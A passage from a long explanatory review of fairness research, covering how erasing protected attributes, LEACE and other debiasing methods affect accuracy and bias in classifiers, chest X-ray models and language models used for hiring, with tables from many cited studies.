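The experiments varied how often the task label matched the attribute, from 50% of cases (no correlation) to 99%. The tests of projection started with classifiers that didn't use the attribute, because each had been trained on examples that all shared one value of it. A good erasure method should have left these classifiers alone, but repeated projection reduced accuracy on the synthetic task to 50%, which is guessing, at every level of correlation. On MultiNLI it reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever there was any correlation,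 and on both Twitter datasets it reduced accuracy to below 60%.

Stopping early can be worse for fairness. On the synthetic data with 80% matching labels, accuracy began to fall around the seventh projection. At that point, changing a sentence's length, the feature the procedure was supposed to remove, shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the erasure.

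These experiments changed the representation but kept the final classifier fixed. Refitting the classifier after each projection might recover some accuracy, at least until the projections had removed the useful features.

Adversarial training did less damage but also removed less of the attribute's influence. Kumar and colleagues measured a classifier's reliance on the attribute by comparing its accuracy on cases where the usual correlation breaks with that of a classifier that doesn't use the attribute. Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, but a substantial amount remained. On the Twitter data, it made no significant difference to reliance on gender or race. When applied to a MultiNLI classifier that had not relied on negation words, adversarial training made the classifier start relying on them.

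### A double loss in image recognition

Wang and colleagues compared adversarial training with other methods in two image tests. In one, the network had to recognise ten kinds of object from 50,000 small pictures. For five kinds, 95% of the training pictures were in colour, and for the other five, 95% were in greyscale. The test set contained every picture in both versions. Colour stood in for a protected attribute, and they measured bias by how unevenly the network assigned each label between the two versions.

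The other test used the CelebA photographs. The network predicted attributes such as smiling or baldness, most of which are more common in one gender. In this test, bias is how much more the predictions leaned towards that gender than the data did, so a negative number means they leaned less. Accuracy is average precision, weighted as if men and women had each attribute equally often.

| | Objects: accuracy | Objects: bias | CelebA: average precision | CelebA: bias |
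|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.5% | 0.074 | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 0.101 | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| Adversarial training, gradient reversal | 84.1% | 0.094 | – | – |
| Separate output layer for each group | 92.0% | 0.004 | 76.3% | −0.035 |

Adversarial training worsened both performance and bias in both tests. Careless tuning doesn't explain this. For CelebA, the researchers searched extensively for good settings and kept the most accurate model among those in which the adversary had made gender at least slightly harder to predict. Without that condition, they would essentially have chosen the ordinary network. The increase in bias on CelebA is less certain because those results, unlike the object results, aren't averaged over five training runs.

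The erasure was also incomplete. On the object pictures, a new linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards. The researchers also trained a network only on colour pictures, so it had no skewed correlation to learn. A linear classifier could still use that network's features to tell colour from greyscale 82% of the time. Features that help to recognise objects evidently also reveal whether a picture is in colour, so suppressing the colour information weakens object recognition.

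The most successful method in the table uses the attribute during training. It gives each group its own output layer on top of a shared network, then adds the layers' scores at prediction time, so it can classify a new picture without a group label. The shared network learns from all the data, which avoids most of the overfitting that can occur with fully separate models. On CelebA, repeating examples of the rarer combinations during training did even better, with an average precision of 77.6% and a bias of −0.061.

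### Student performance

An erasure method can also fail because the gap has another cause. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues audited models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Adaptive learning systems use these predictions to decide what a student should practise.

The researchers applied adversarial training to four models of Open University students, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured unfairness as the area between the ROC curves for men and women, which the table lists as the gap. A ROC curve shows the share of real positives a model finds at each false positive rate. A gap of 0 means that the model ranks students equally well in both groups.

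| Pressure (λ) | AKT: AUC | AKT: gap | Other three models: AUC | Other three models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.839 | 0.019 | 0.839–0.841 | 0.015–0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.838 | 0.018 | 0.838–0.840 | 0.014–0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.839 | 0.017 | 0.838–0.840 | 0.015–0.020 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.004 | 0.837–0.839 | 0.017–0.018 |

Weak pressure changed nothing beyond normal variation between training runs. Full pressure nearly closed the gap in AKT, a model that tracks the difficulty of individual questions, but lowered its AUC by 13 points, a very bad trade-off. Even the smaller gap is uncertain, because such an inaccurate model produces noisy curves and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). If the gap did narrow, it did so by levelling down, making the model worse for the group it had served better.

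The other three models are harder to explain, since full pressure barely affected them. Their adversaries predicted gender no better than chance, so the representations held little gender information that an adversary could find, yet the gap remained. Dang and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from noisier labels or less data for one group, which erasure can't fix.

The same pattern appeared in a much larger collection of maths answers, where the attribute was eligibility for free school meals or similar support. Full pressure lowered AUC by 0.4 to 0.7 points across the four models and left the gap essentially unchanged.

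### When the same deletion helps and harms

Whether erasing a feature makes a classifier fairer also depends on which other features the classifier has access to. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that for almost any feature, deleting it makes the most accurate classifier less fair with one set of other features and fairer with another. This can happen even if the feature is unrelated to both group membership and the outcome.

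In a hypothetical pool of twelve applicants, groups A and B each have six people, three of them qualified. A yes-or-no feature is "yes" for one qualified and one unqualified person in each group, so on its own it doesn't help predict a person's group or whether they are qualified.

Suppose the classifier's other features distinguish all but three of twelve people. Those three look identical, but one is a qualified member of B, for whom the feature is "yes", and two are unqualified members of A, for whom it is "no". With the feature, the classifier gets all twelve right. Without it, the most accurate rule rejects all three, including the qualified member of B. Deleting the feature therefore makes the classifier less accurate and also less fair, because its only mistake is in B.

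Now suppose the other features only sort the twelve into three sets of four, each containing one qualified and one unqualified person from each group. Without the yes-or-no feature, the classifier can only guess, and it guesses equally badly for both groups. With the feature, it can get eight of the twelve right, but the gaps in false negative and false positive rates average 33 points. Deleting the feature now makes the classifier fairer and less accurate. (The guessing case comes from the paper. The other case replaces the paper's own example, whose listed features don't give the result it reports.)

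Lechner and colleagues also showed that no useful representation can guarantee fairness in every setting. Any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer will badly violate demographic parity in some population. So a lender that receives "cleaned" data from someone else still has to test its models on its own applicants.

### Erasing as little as possible

Much of the damage from null-space projection comes from removing too many directions. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes as few as possible. The method relies on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the attribute if and only if every group has the same average representation. It therefore only needs to make these averages equal, which it does with the smallest possible average change to the representations.

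LEACE first rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. It then removes the directions along which the groups' averages differ and reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, it removes only one direction. In a test of erasing grammatical categories from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and still left some of the information.

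The LEACE researchers also tried to reduce gender bias in a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. To measure fairness, they calculated the gap between the shares of men and women in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly, then combined these gaps across professions.

| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
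| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points, a much better tradeoff than adversarial training achieved in the image tests. But refitting the classifier, which designers would often do, undid about two thirds of the gain in fairness.

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports similar benefits from applying two related linear methods to models that predict helpfulness in four domains, including Stack Overflow. Erasure narrowed gaps in true positive rates, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. Erasing random directions changed little, so the improvement came from the specific directions the methods removed. The gender gaps were small to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

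LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that after LEACE, a nonlinear classifier could still recover gender with 96.3% accuracy from a standard set of word representations and 98.6% from biographies. Other methods reduced the accuracy on word representations to about 53%, close to guessing, but they also lowered a score for how well the representations capture word similarity, from 0.70 to less than 0.60, while LEACE left it at 0.69. In face recognition tests, *TEMPER* (2026) found that LEACE reduced a linear classifier to about chance, but a small neural network could recover gender and ethnicity as well as it could without erasure.

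Even minimal erasure causes problems when the attribute is closely tied to the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which is used to treat one. A chest tube isn't a legally protected attribute, but it reveals a patient's treatment history, which a hospital might want to hide before sharing its data. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

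Suppose a linear classifier's score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, with or without a tube. The average score is then 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE makes the two averages equal, for example by lowering every score for a patient with a tube by 0.77. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores 0.23 on average, while one without a tube still scores 1. He and colleagues proved that some distortion of this kind is unavoidable whenever the task and the attribute are correlated and a linear classifier remains useful. Their result is closely related to Zhao and Gordon's bound.

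The distortion appeared in the real data. The last column in the table is for a modified version of LEACE that makes the averages equal separately among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without one.

| AUC | Before erasure | LEACE | Modified LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, all patients | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear classifier, untreated collapsed lungs | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
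| Linear classifier, treated collapsed lungs | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Small neural network, all patients | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

(The rows for treated and untreated lungs compare them with X-rays that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.)

LEACE made the linear classifier less accurate and, if fairness means detecting the illness equally well with and without a tube, less fair. Overall AUC fell by nearly 18 points, and the gap between the two groups of patients reversed and grew from 6 points to 19. The neural network lost only 2 points overall, because it can still use much of the information that LEACE makes unavailable to linear classifiers.

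The modified method hid the tube about as well as LEACE did and avoided three quarters of the linear classifier's loss. Fitting it requires data that records both the diagnosis and the attribute, but the designer can then apply it to new patients without knowing either. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to also preserve the linear relationship between the features and the task. He and colleagues found that this extension hardly differed from LEACE once they refitted the linear classifier, since both methods remove the same direction. A third method subtracts the average difference between groups from each representation. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than it was before any erasure.

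He and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, using four image networks. Most of the pairs were only weakly correlated, and LEACE did little harm to the linear classifiers. The modified version had a clear advantage only in the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, and its average improvement over all 85 did not pass the statistical test they had set in advance. A designer can therefore estimate the risk before erasing an attribute by checking how strongly it correlates with the outcome.

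## Language models in which reducing one bias worsens another

The networks in the previous section each did one job, but a single large language model can screen job applicants, draft letters and judge whether a comment is abusive. It can do all of these because its developers train it to predict the next word in a very wide range of text and then to follow instructions. That text mixes ideas about gender, race, religion and work, so an edit aimed at one stereotype can change the model's answers about another.

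### How a language model screens applicants

An employer can turn a language model into a classifier by giving it a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the candidate. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the employer treats the resulting "Yes" or "No" as the decision. Usually nobody has trained the model on the employer's past decisions, so the employer can't drop a race or gender column and refit the model without it. Deleting names and pronouns from the résumé helps only partly, because the name of a college can also reveal race or gender.

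To reduce a bias in a language model, designers can add an instruction to the prompt, alter the values the model computes as it runs, edit some of its weights or train it further. These changes may also affect the model's answers to unrelated questions, whereas dropping race from a bank's credit model changes only the credit scores.

### One target, four kinds of stereotype

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), Chand, Baca and Ferrara tested whether reducing one bias worsens others in ten open models with 1 to 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They tried to reduce stereotypes about one subject at a time (gender, race, religion or profession), then measured stereotypes about all four.

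The measurements came from StereoSet, a collection of short texts. One item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers three continuations. The first is a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), the second contradicts it (he went to college and is a teacher), and the third is irrelevant (dogs have funny tails). Let L be the percentage of items for which the model finds at least one of the relevant continuations more probable than the irrelevant one. Let S be the percentage for which it finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so that 50 is ideal. The combined score is

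L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit lowers S to 55 and L to 78, the score falls to 70.2, even though the model now chooses stereotypes less often.

The researchers tried four methods, which differed a good deal in how often they reduced S for the subject they targeted.

| Method | What it does | Runs in which S fell for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Removes one direction from the second-to-last layer | 35% |
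| Activation patching | Removes the same direction from the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | Adds an instruction and examples of neutral statements | 45% |
| BiasEdit | Alters weights to make the stereotype and its opposite equally probable | 72.5% |

BiasEdit's lead may be partly an artefact, because the researchers trained it on StereoSet items. Its results also varied the most.

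The 160 runs covered every combination of ten models, four methods and four targets. The combined score for the target improved significantly in only 20.6% of them. Each run also measured the three subjects it had not targeted, and 31.5% of these 480 measurements became significantly worse. On average, targeting profession lowered the profession score by 3.16 points. Targeting race lowered the race score by 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20.

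These averages are weaker evidence than they look. Each covers 40 runs, and the published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 9 points, so many runs probably improved the score while others made it much worse. The two profession results barely pass the 5% significance threshold, and with 16 pairings of target and subject, about one would pass by chance. Chand and colleagues give no significance test for the 1.70. The 31.5% is more convincing, since chance would produce far fewer significant losses.

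The combined score also doesn't show whether a loss comes from more stereotyping or from worse language. L fell on average in seven of the ten models. Qwen2.5-3B is the study's nearest case to a double loss, because it got worse on both parts, preferring stereotypes and irrelevant sentences more often.

Chand and colleagues think the side effects occur because the model's representations of these subjects overlap. Western writing often discusses religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and particular jobs, so a direction in the model that separates "Black person" from "White person" probably also carries information about religion and work. Removing that direction would affect all of these subjects, much as removing hair colour changed how the lipstick classifier used earrings. Religion did show the largest side effects, both good and bad, but StereoSet has only 78 items about religion,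 so a single changed answer moves S by 1.3 points.

### Stereotype scores and real decisions

StereoSet has no records of who repaid a loan or did well in a job, so nobody can use it to calculate error rates or compare them between groups. A model might assign a high probability to the stereotype about the Hispanic neighbour and still make the same decision about two identical résumés. It might also reach an ideal S of 50 by favouring stereotypes about one group and reversing them for another.

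Chand and colleagues acknowledge criticism that some items contain mistakes or describe associations that aren't harmful, and that the collection reflects modern English-speaking cultures. The study is good evidence that a narrow edit can have wide effects, but it doesn't show whether anyone would lose an interview as a result.

### Side effects that help

When biases have overlapping representations, reducing one can also reduce others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes a method that targeted only gender and race in three small models, yet scores for religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance improved too. The test used pairs of sentences, and again a model should ideally prefer the stereotyped one half the time. Overall, BERT's preference for it fell from 60.5% to 51.9%. TinyBERT's fell from 58.2% to 46.2%, which is below 50%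 but closer to it than before.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, had earlier reported side effects of both kinds. The researchers chose 29 features, which are directions inside the model that become active when a text concerns a certain topic, and strengthened or weakened each one while the model answered questions. With settings between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge, but its accuracy dropped sharply outside that range.

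Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The two scores rose together, so this is not a trade-off between the two biases. A designer who relied on the label would have strengthened the feature and made the model more biased, because the label described the texts that activate the feature, which is a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers. Strengthening either of two other features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to lower all nine kinds of bias tested, although the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy.

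### When the right answer depends on the group

Most fairness tests for language models reward treating all groups identically. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 of them and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 without recognising any difference between groups. But some questions require the model to distinguish between groups. For example, a model might be told that a shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, then asked which the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion.

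The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. For half the questions in each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and for the other half it doesn't. Four sets concern facts, such as US law or which groups are over-represented in an occupation. The other four require value judgements, such as which of two insults does more harm.

Difference awareness is the share of the first thousand questions for which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of the correct picks and the times the model wrongly picks a group in the second thousand. If a model picks the right group 700 times in the first thousand and wrongly picks a group 300 times in the second, both measures are 0.70. If a debiasing prompt reduces these counts to 400 and 100, contextual awareness rises to 0.80, but difference awareness falls to 0.40.

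Wang and colleagues tested three of the larger models of 2024 with four debiasing prompts from earlier research. They told the models in one prompt to give an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes, and warned them in another that using protected characteristics was illegal. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum, possibly because the prompts made the models less likely to reject both groups.

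The prompts had larger effects on the value judgements, but the factual questions are better evidence of harm, because a wrong statement about employment figures is an error, while people can reasonably disagree with the researchers about value questions such as affirmative action. Overall accuracy may not have fallen, since the same prompts probably help with questions where groups should be treated alike. Prompts that encouraged the models to recognise differences instead led them to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

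*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that failing to recognise race can produce bias. The researchers compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When they asked directly whether "black" goes with guilt, weapons or bad traits, alignment cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when they asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with such terms, it paired "black" with the negative term 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1% before alignment and compared with 50% for random pairing.

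They argue that the aligned model treated the two words as colours, so the safeguards it had learned for race did not apply. In a smaller version of the model, they replaced the internal representations of the two words with those from a phrase that was plainly about race. This lowered the rate of negative pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The experiment supports that explanation, but it also raises the possibility that the original pairings had little to do with race. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the rate was almost unchanged at 93.6%, and describing a revolver as black in colour is not a racial stereotype. When typically Black and White first names replaced the colours, the rate was 38.5%, a tendency in the opposite direction. Résumés contain names, so that figure is probably the most relevant to hiring.

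### Telling a model to correct itself

A user who suspects an answer is biased can ask the model to check it. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models not specially trained for the task. The prompt gave each model a question and an earlier answer, and asked it to look for bias and stereotypes and write a fairer answer. The average in the table covers eight benchmarks, including two of science and maths questions.

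| Accuracy before → after self-correction | Predicting income | Judging credit | Detecting toxic comments | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.3 → 49.2 | 43.6 → 18.8 | 65.8 → 45.1 | 70.4 → 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 → 63.7 | 53.8 → 47.1 | 72.7 → 68.3 | 77.4 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1 → 37.1 | 52.2 → 33.2 | 72.4 → 20.6 | 77.5 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 → 6.9 | 11.6 → 8.0 | 67.3 → 29.1 | 52.3 → 42.8 |

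Every model did worse on all three classification tasks. A score of 20.6% on a yes-or-no question is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of the answers were probably refusals or in a form the researchers couldn't score. In a related test, Feng and colleagues saw models respond to debiasing prompts with refusals and incoherent rewrites. Self-correction did help two of the models with questions designed to have no answer, where caution is the right response. Llama's accuracy on these questions rose from 33.5% to 57.8%.

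The three classification tasks come from a fairness benchmark, but these scores measure accuracy, not the gap between groups. The study therefore shows a large loss of performance, but not whether the remaining answers were more or less fair.

Training can prevent the loss. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which a biased answer is followed by a corrected one, and its average rose to 81.7%, or 82.1% with self-correction. A version trained only to answer directly without bias averaged 78.3%, but this fell to 44.2% when it was prompted to correct itself. Training on unbiased answers alone evidently did not teach the model to revise biased ones.

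In one of the paper's examples of successful correction, the "debiased" model became more accurate by relying more on gender. The task was to predict whether a 50-year-old married man in a skilled trade earned over $50,000 in the 1990s. The model first answered no, which was wrong. The corrected answer, yes, was based partly on the strong link between being a married man and having a high income.

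### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that debiasing a language model can work well. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They measured bias as the difference between groups in how often the model recommended an interview.

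Every prompt also included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a simple job description, the warnings seemed to work, and four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and White candidates. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small, one of the open models, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed similar gaps, and their written explanations never mentioned race or gender.

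To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average difference between the model's activations for Black and White people, and for men and women, which gave them a direction for race and one for gender at every layer. Deleting those directions, as null-space projection does, left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers instead moved each representation to the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a historically Black college, even though the directions came from a separate, synthetic dataset.

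The table shows the loss of general knowledge (measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU) and the share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic test.

| | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
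| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

For three of the models, the loss of knowledge is small compared with the benefit of removing the bias. The changes in acceptance rates are more troubling. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. If two groups of equal size move to a common rate between their old ones, the overall rate changes by at most half the gap. Even with gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, the two corrections together could raise the overall rate by at most 12 points, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient in general.

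The study can't show whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates, because nobody knew which candidates would do the job well. MMLU measures knowledge of school and university subjects, and a model could keep all of that knowledge while getting worse at evaluating résumés.

### Why the hiring results were better

The tasks differ in whether the group should affect the answer. In the hiring test, the résumés were identical apart from the clues to race and gender, so the same decision was right for every version. In Wang and colleagues' questions, the group determines the answer, and in StereoSet it is often what the text is about. This difference is probably the most important reason for the contrast, since the same edit could easily improve results on the hiring test and worsen them on the other two.

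The methods also differ. For logit steering and activation patching, Chand and colleagues calculated each direction in a model's final layer, then removed it from earlier layers too, where it may have represented something else. Karvonen and Marks calculated a separate direction for each layer and used the midpoint instead of deleting the direction. Plain deletion failed in the Gemma-3 models, which suggests that such choices matter.

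Model size may also matter. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more of their ability to recognise relevant sentences, and that the smaller Gemma-3 model's MMLU score fell more than the larger one's. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to edit race in models with only 2 to 3 billion weights. The edits removed about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

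The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Karvonen and Marks didn't test for bias by age, disability or religion, so they could have missed the kind of side effect that Chand and colleagues were looking for. Testing the midpoint edit on Wang and colleagues' legal questions would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of the task. The edit applies only while the model is running, so an employer could use it to screen résumés and switch it off before asking whether a dress code has to allow a hijab.

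## How often debiasing methods lower both accuracy and fairness

The cases so far show that accuracy and fairness can both fall, but not how often, because researchers tend to write up surprising results. Benchmark studies give a better idea of the rate because they apply many debiasing methods to many datasets and count the outcomes. Most of these methods don't remove a protected attribute but instead, for example, give certain training examples more weight or change a finished model's answers, so the rates describe debiasing in general.

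### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on five public datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. They considered one protected attribute at a time, which produced eight tasks, such as predicting income while narrowing the gap between men and women. For each task they trained seven models, from logistic regression to neural networks, and repeated every test 50 times with a new random split between training and test data.

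A scenario in this study is one method applied to one task with one model, and judged by one measure. The same debiased model can therefore count as a success in one scenario and a failure in another. Averaged over 11 measures of performance, performance fell significantly in 53% of scenarios. Accuracy alone fell in 66%. Fairness improved significantly in 46%, but the rate depended heavily on the measure:

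| Gap between groups | Significantly narrower |
|---|---|
| Rate of positive predictions | 59% |
| True positive rate | 52% |
| True and false positive rates, averaged | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 24% |

In the remaining 54% of scenarios, fairness either got worse or did not change significantly.

Performance and fairness both got worse in 25% of cases. This figure is weaker evidence than the others because it counts single runs without a significance test. A method that did nothing would score below the original model's average accuracy in about half of its runs and show a wider fairness gap than the original's average in about half. If accuracy and fairness varied independently, both would be worse in about a quarter of runs by chance.

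Methods differed in how often they lowered both accuracy and fairness. Reweighing, which changes only how much each training example counts, did so in 12% of cases. One version of a method that randomly changes some predictions to equalise error rates did so in 68%, which is too often for chance to explain.

One reason for the losses is that a method often targets one fairness measure and damages another. Reject option classification changes a model's least certain predictions, usually in favour of the disadvantaged group. The version that targets demographic parity worsened both accuracy and parity in only 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the averaged gap in true and false positive rates in 22.6%. The version that targets the averaged gap worsened both accuracy and that gap in 17.3% of runs, and both accuracy and parity in 32.0%.

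None of the 17 methods simply drops the protected attribute. The early method from Zemel and colleagues is the closest to representation erasure. It usually traded performance for fairness. It improved fairness in 71% of scenarios, more than any other method, but caused large losses of performance in 89%.

### Comparing a method with random overwriting

A gap between groups can narrow merely because a model has become less accurate. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone, for example, has no gap in positive predictions. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues used Fairea, a baseline that Hort and colleagues introduced in 2021. Fairea overwrites a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the most common outcome in the data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Each step usually lowers accuracy and narrows the gap, and a debiasing method should at least offer a better trade-off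 between the two.

In the earlier screening example, the group-aware model was 80% accurate and flagged 44% of group A and 28% of group B. Overwriting a random half of its predictions with "healthy" lowers those rates to 22% and 14% on average, which narrows the gap from 16 points to 8. Calling everyone healthy would be 70% accurate, so the half-overwritten model is 75% accurate on average. A debiasing method that also narrowed the gap to 8 points would be worse than random overwriting if it were 73% accurate, but a good trade-off if it were 78% accurate.

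Reweighing either made a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness or improved both in 77% of runs, compared with 13% for the method that most often lowered both. No method was best in more than 30% of scenarios.

Fairea doesn't work for the gap in overall error rates, because overwriting predictions can widen it. The screening model misclassified 20% of each group. If it labeled everyone healthy, it would misclassify the 40% of group A and 20% of group B who are ill. This is another example of the conflict Zhao and Gordon described, and it probably explains why the method based on Zemel's idea ranked second on average for demographic parity but fifteenth of 17 for equal error rates.

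### Fairness gains that disappear on new data

A debiasing method can also fail because it corrects a gap that was partly an accident of the training data. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested three debiasing methods on nine public datasets, repeating each experiment on 100 different splits between training and test data. On four of the datasets, none of the methods achieved full fairness on the test data. On nearly all of the nine, the results varied widely, and on many splits the debiased model was less fair than the original. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. A researcher who tried only one split could have reported either success or failure with the same method and dataset.

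Two of the methods were at a disadvantage because they were tested on fairness measures they don't target. Reweighing aims at demographic parity, which none of the nine experiments measured, and a method that aims at equalised odds was also judged on other measures in most of them. The third method, which the researchers wrote themselves, aims at whichever gap the experiment measures, but it did not succeed consistently either.

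Small groups make the problem much worse. Suppose a model's true miss rate for positive cases is 25% in a minority group and 20% in the majority, a gap of 5 points. The data contain hundreds of positive cases from the majority but only 20 from the minority, so each missed minority case adds 5 points to that group's measured miss rate. The model will miss 5 of the 20 on average, but in a given sample it could easily miss from 2 to 9. The minority's measured miss rate could therefore be from 10% to 45%, and the apparent gap could range from 10 points in the minority's favour to 25 points against it.

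Suppose the model happens to miss 8 of the 20 in the training data, or 40%. A debiasing method measures a gap of 20 points and lowers the minority's miss rate by 20 points to close it. On new data, the minority's miss rate falls from 25% to about 5%, which turns a 5-point gap into a gap of about 15 points in the other direction.

Agrawal and colleagues proved a general version of this for training objectives that combine errors and a fairness penalty, like the one from Dwork and colleagues. The result of a test varies partly by chance, and for each group the penalty contributes an amount to the variance in proportion to

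(1 − λ)² × k² × σ² / π

Here π is the group's share of the population, σ² is how much the measured outcome varies among its members, and k is how sharply the penalty responds to a change in the group's rate. As before, a smaller λ puts more weight on fairness. If two groups differ only in that one is half the size of the other, the smaller group contributes twice as much variance. The researchers confirmed on 20,000 synthetic records that fairness results become less stable as a group's share shrinks.

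If full correction overshoots, a weaker correction may do better. In the example, lowering the minority's rate by 10 points instead of 20 would leave a gap of 5 points in the minority's favour instead of 15. Agrawal and colleagues found that partial debiasing made the model fairer than full debiasing did in 12 of 27 combinations of method and experiment.

Random differences between training runs cause similar problems. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022) reports a test on synthetic data that varied how strongly the protected attribute correlated with the outcome. With weak and moderate correlations, the debiasing methods removed the gap in positive predictions and left the model as accurate as an unbiased one. With the strongest correlation, one method still reduced the average gap to 1 point, but individual runs typically differed from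 that average by about 13 points. A designer who trains a model only once or a few times therefore can't count on a gap close to the average.

### Which groups gain and which lose

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, measured the effects of debiasing on each group separately. It tested eight methods on 44 tasks from the same five datasets, and 32 of those tasks involved a single protected attribute. A positive prediction in these tasks counts as a favourable outcome, such as a good credit rating. The table shows how often the methods significantly changed each rate in the 256 combinations of method and single-attribute task.

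| | Better-off group: rose | Better-off group: fell | Worse-off group: rose | Worse-off group: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 7.4% | 52.0% | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate | 7.4% | 50.8% | 55.5% | 4.3% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 2.7% |

The methods usually helped the worse-off group and hurt the better-off group. The same happened when the researchers divided people into four groups by two attributes at once, such as sex and race. The most disadvantaged group received more positive predictions in 57 of 84 combinations, and the most advantaged received fewer in 41.

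FairSMOTE, which adds artificial training records to balance the groups, raised the true positive rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points in the worse-off group and lowered it by 3.5 in the better-off group. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, although the gains and losses don't cancel out. It isn't clear that the models got better at judging anyone, because all three rates moved in the same direction within each group, as they would if someone lowered the decision threshold for one group and raised it for the other.

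Of the eight methods, adversarial debiasing is the most similar to representation erasure, and it was among the least reliable. It reduced positive predictions for the worse-off group in 4 of 32 tasks, which was half of all such cases in the study.

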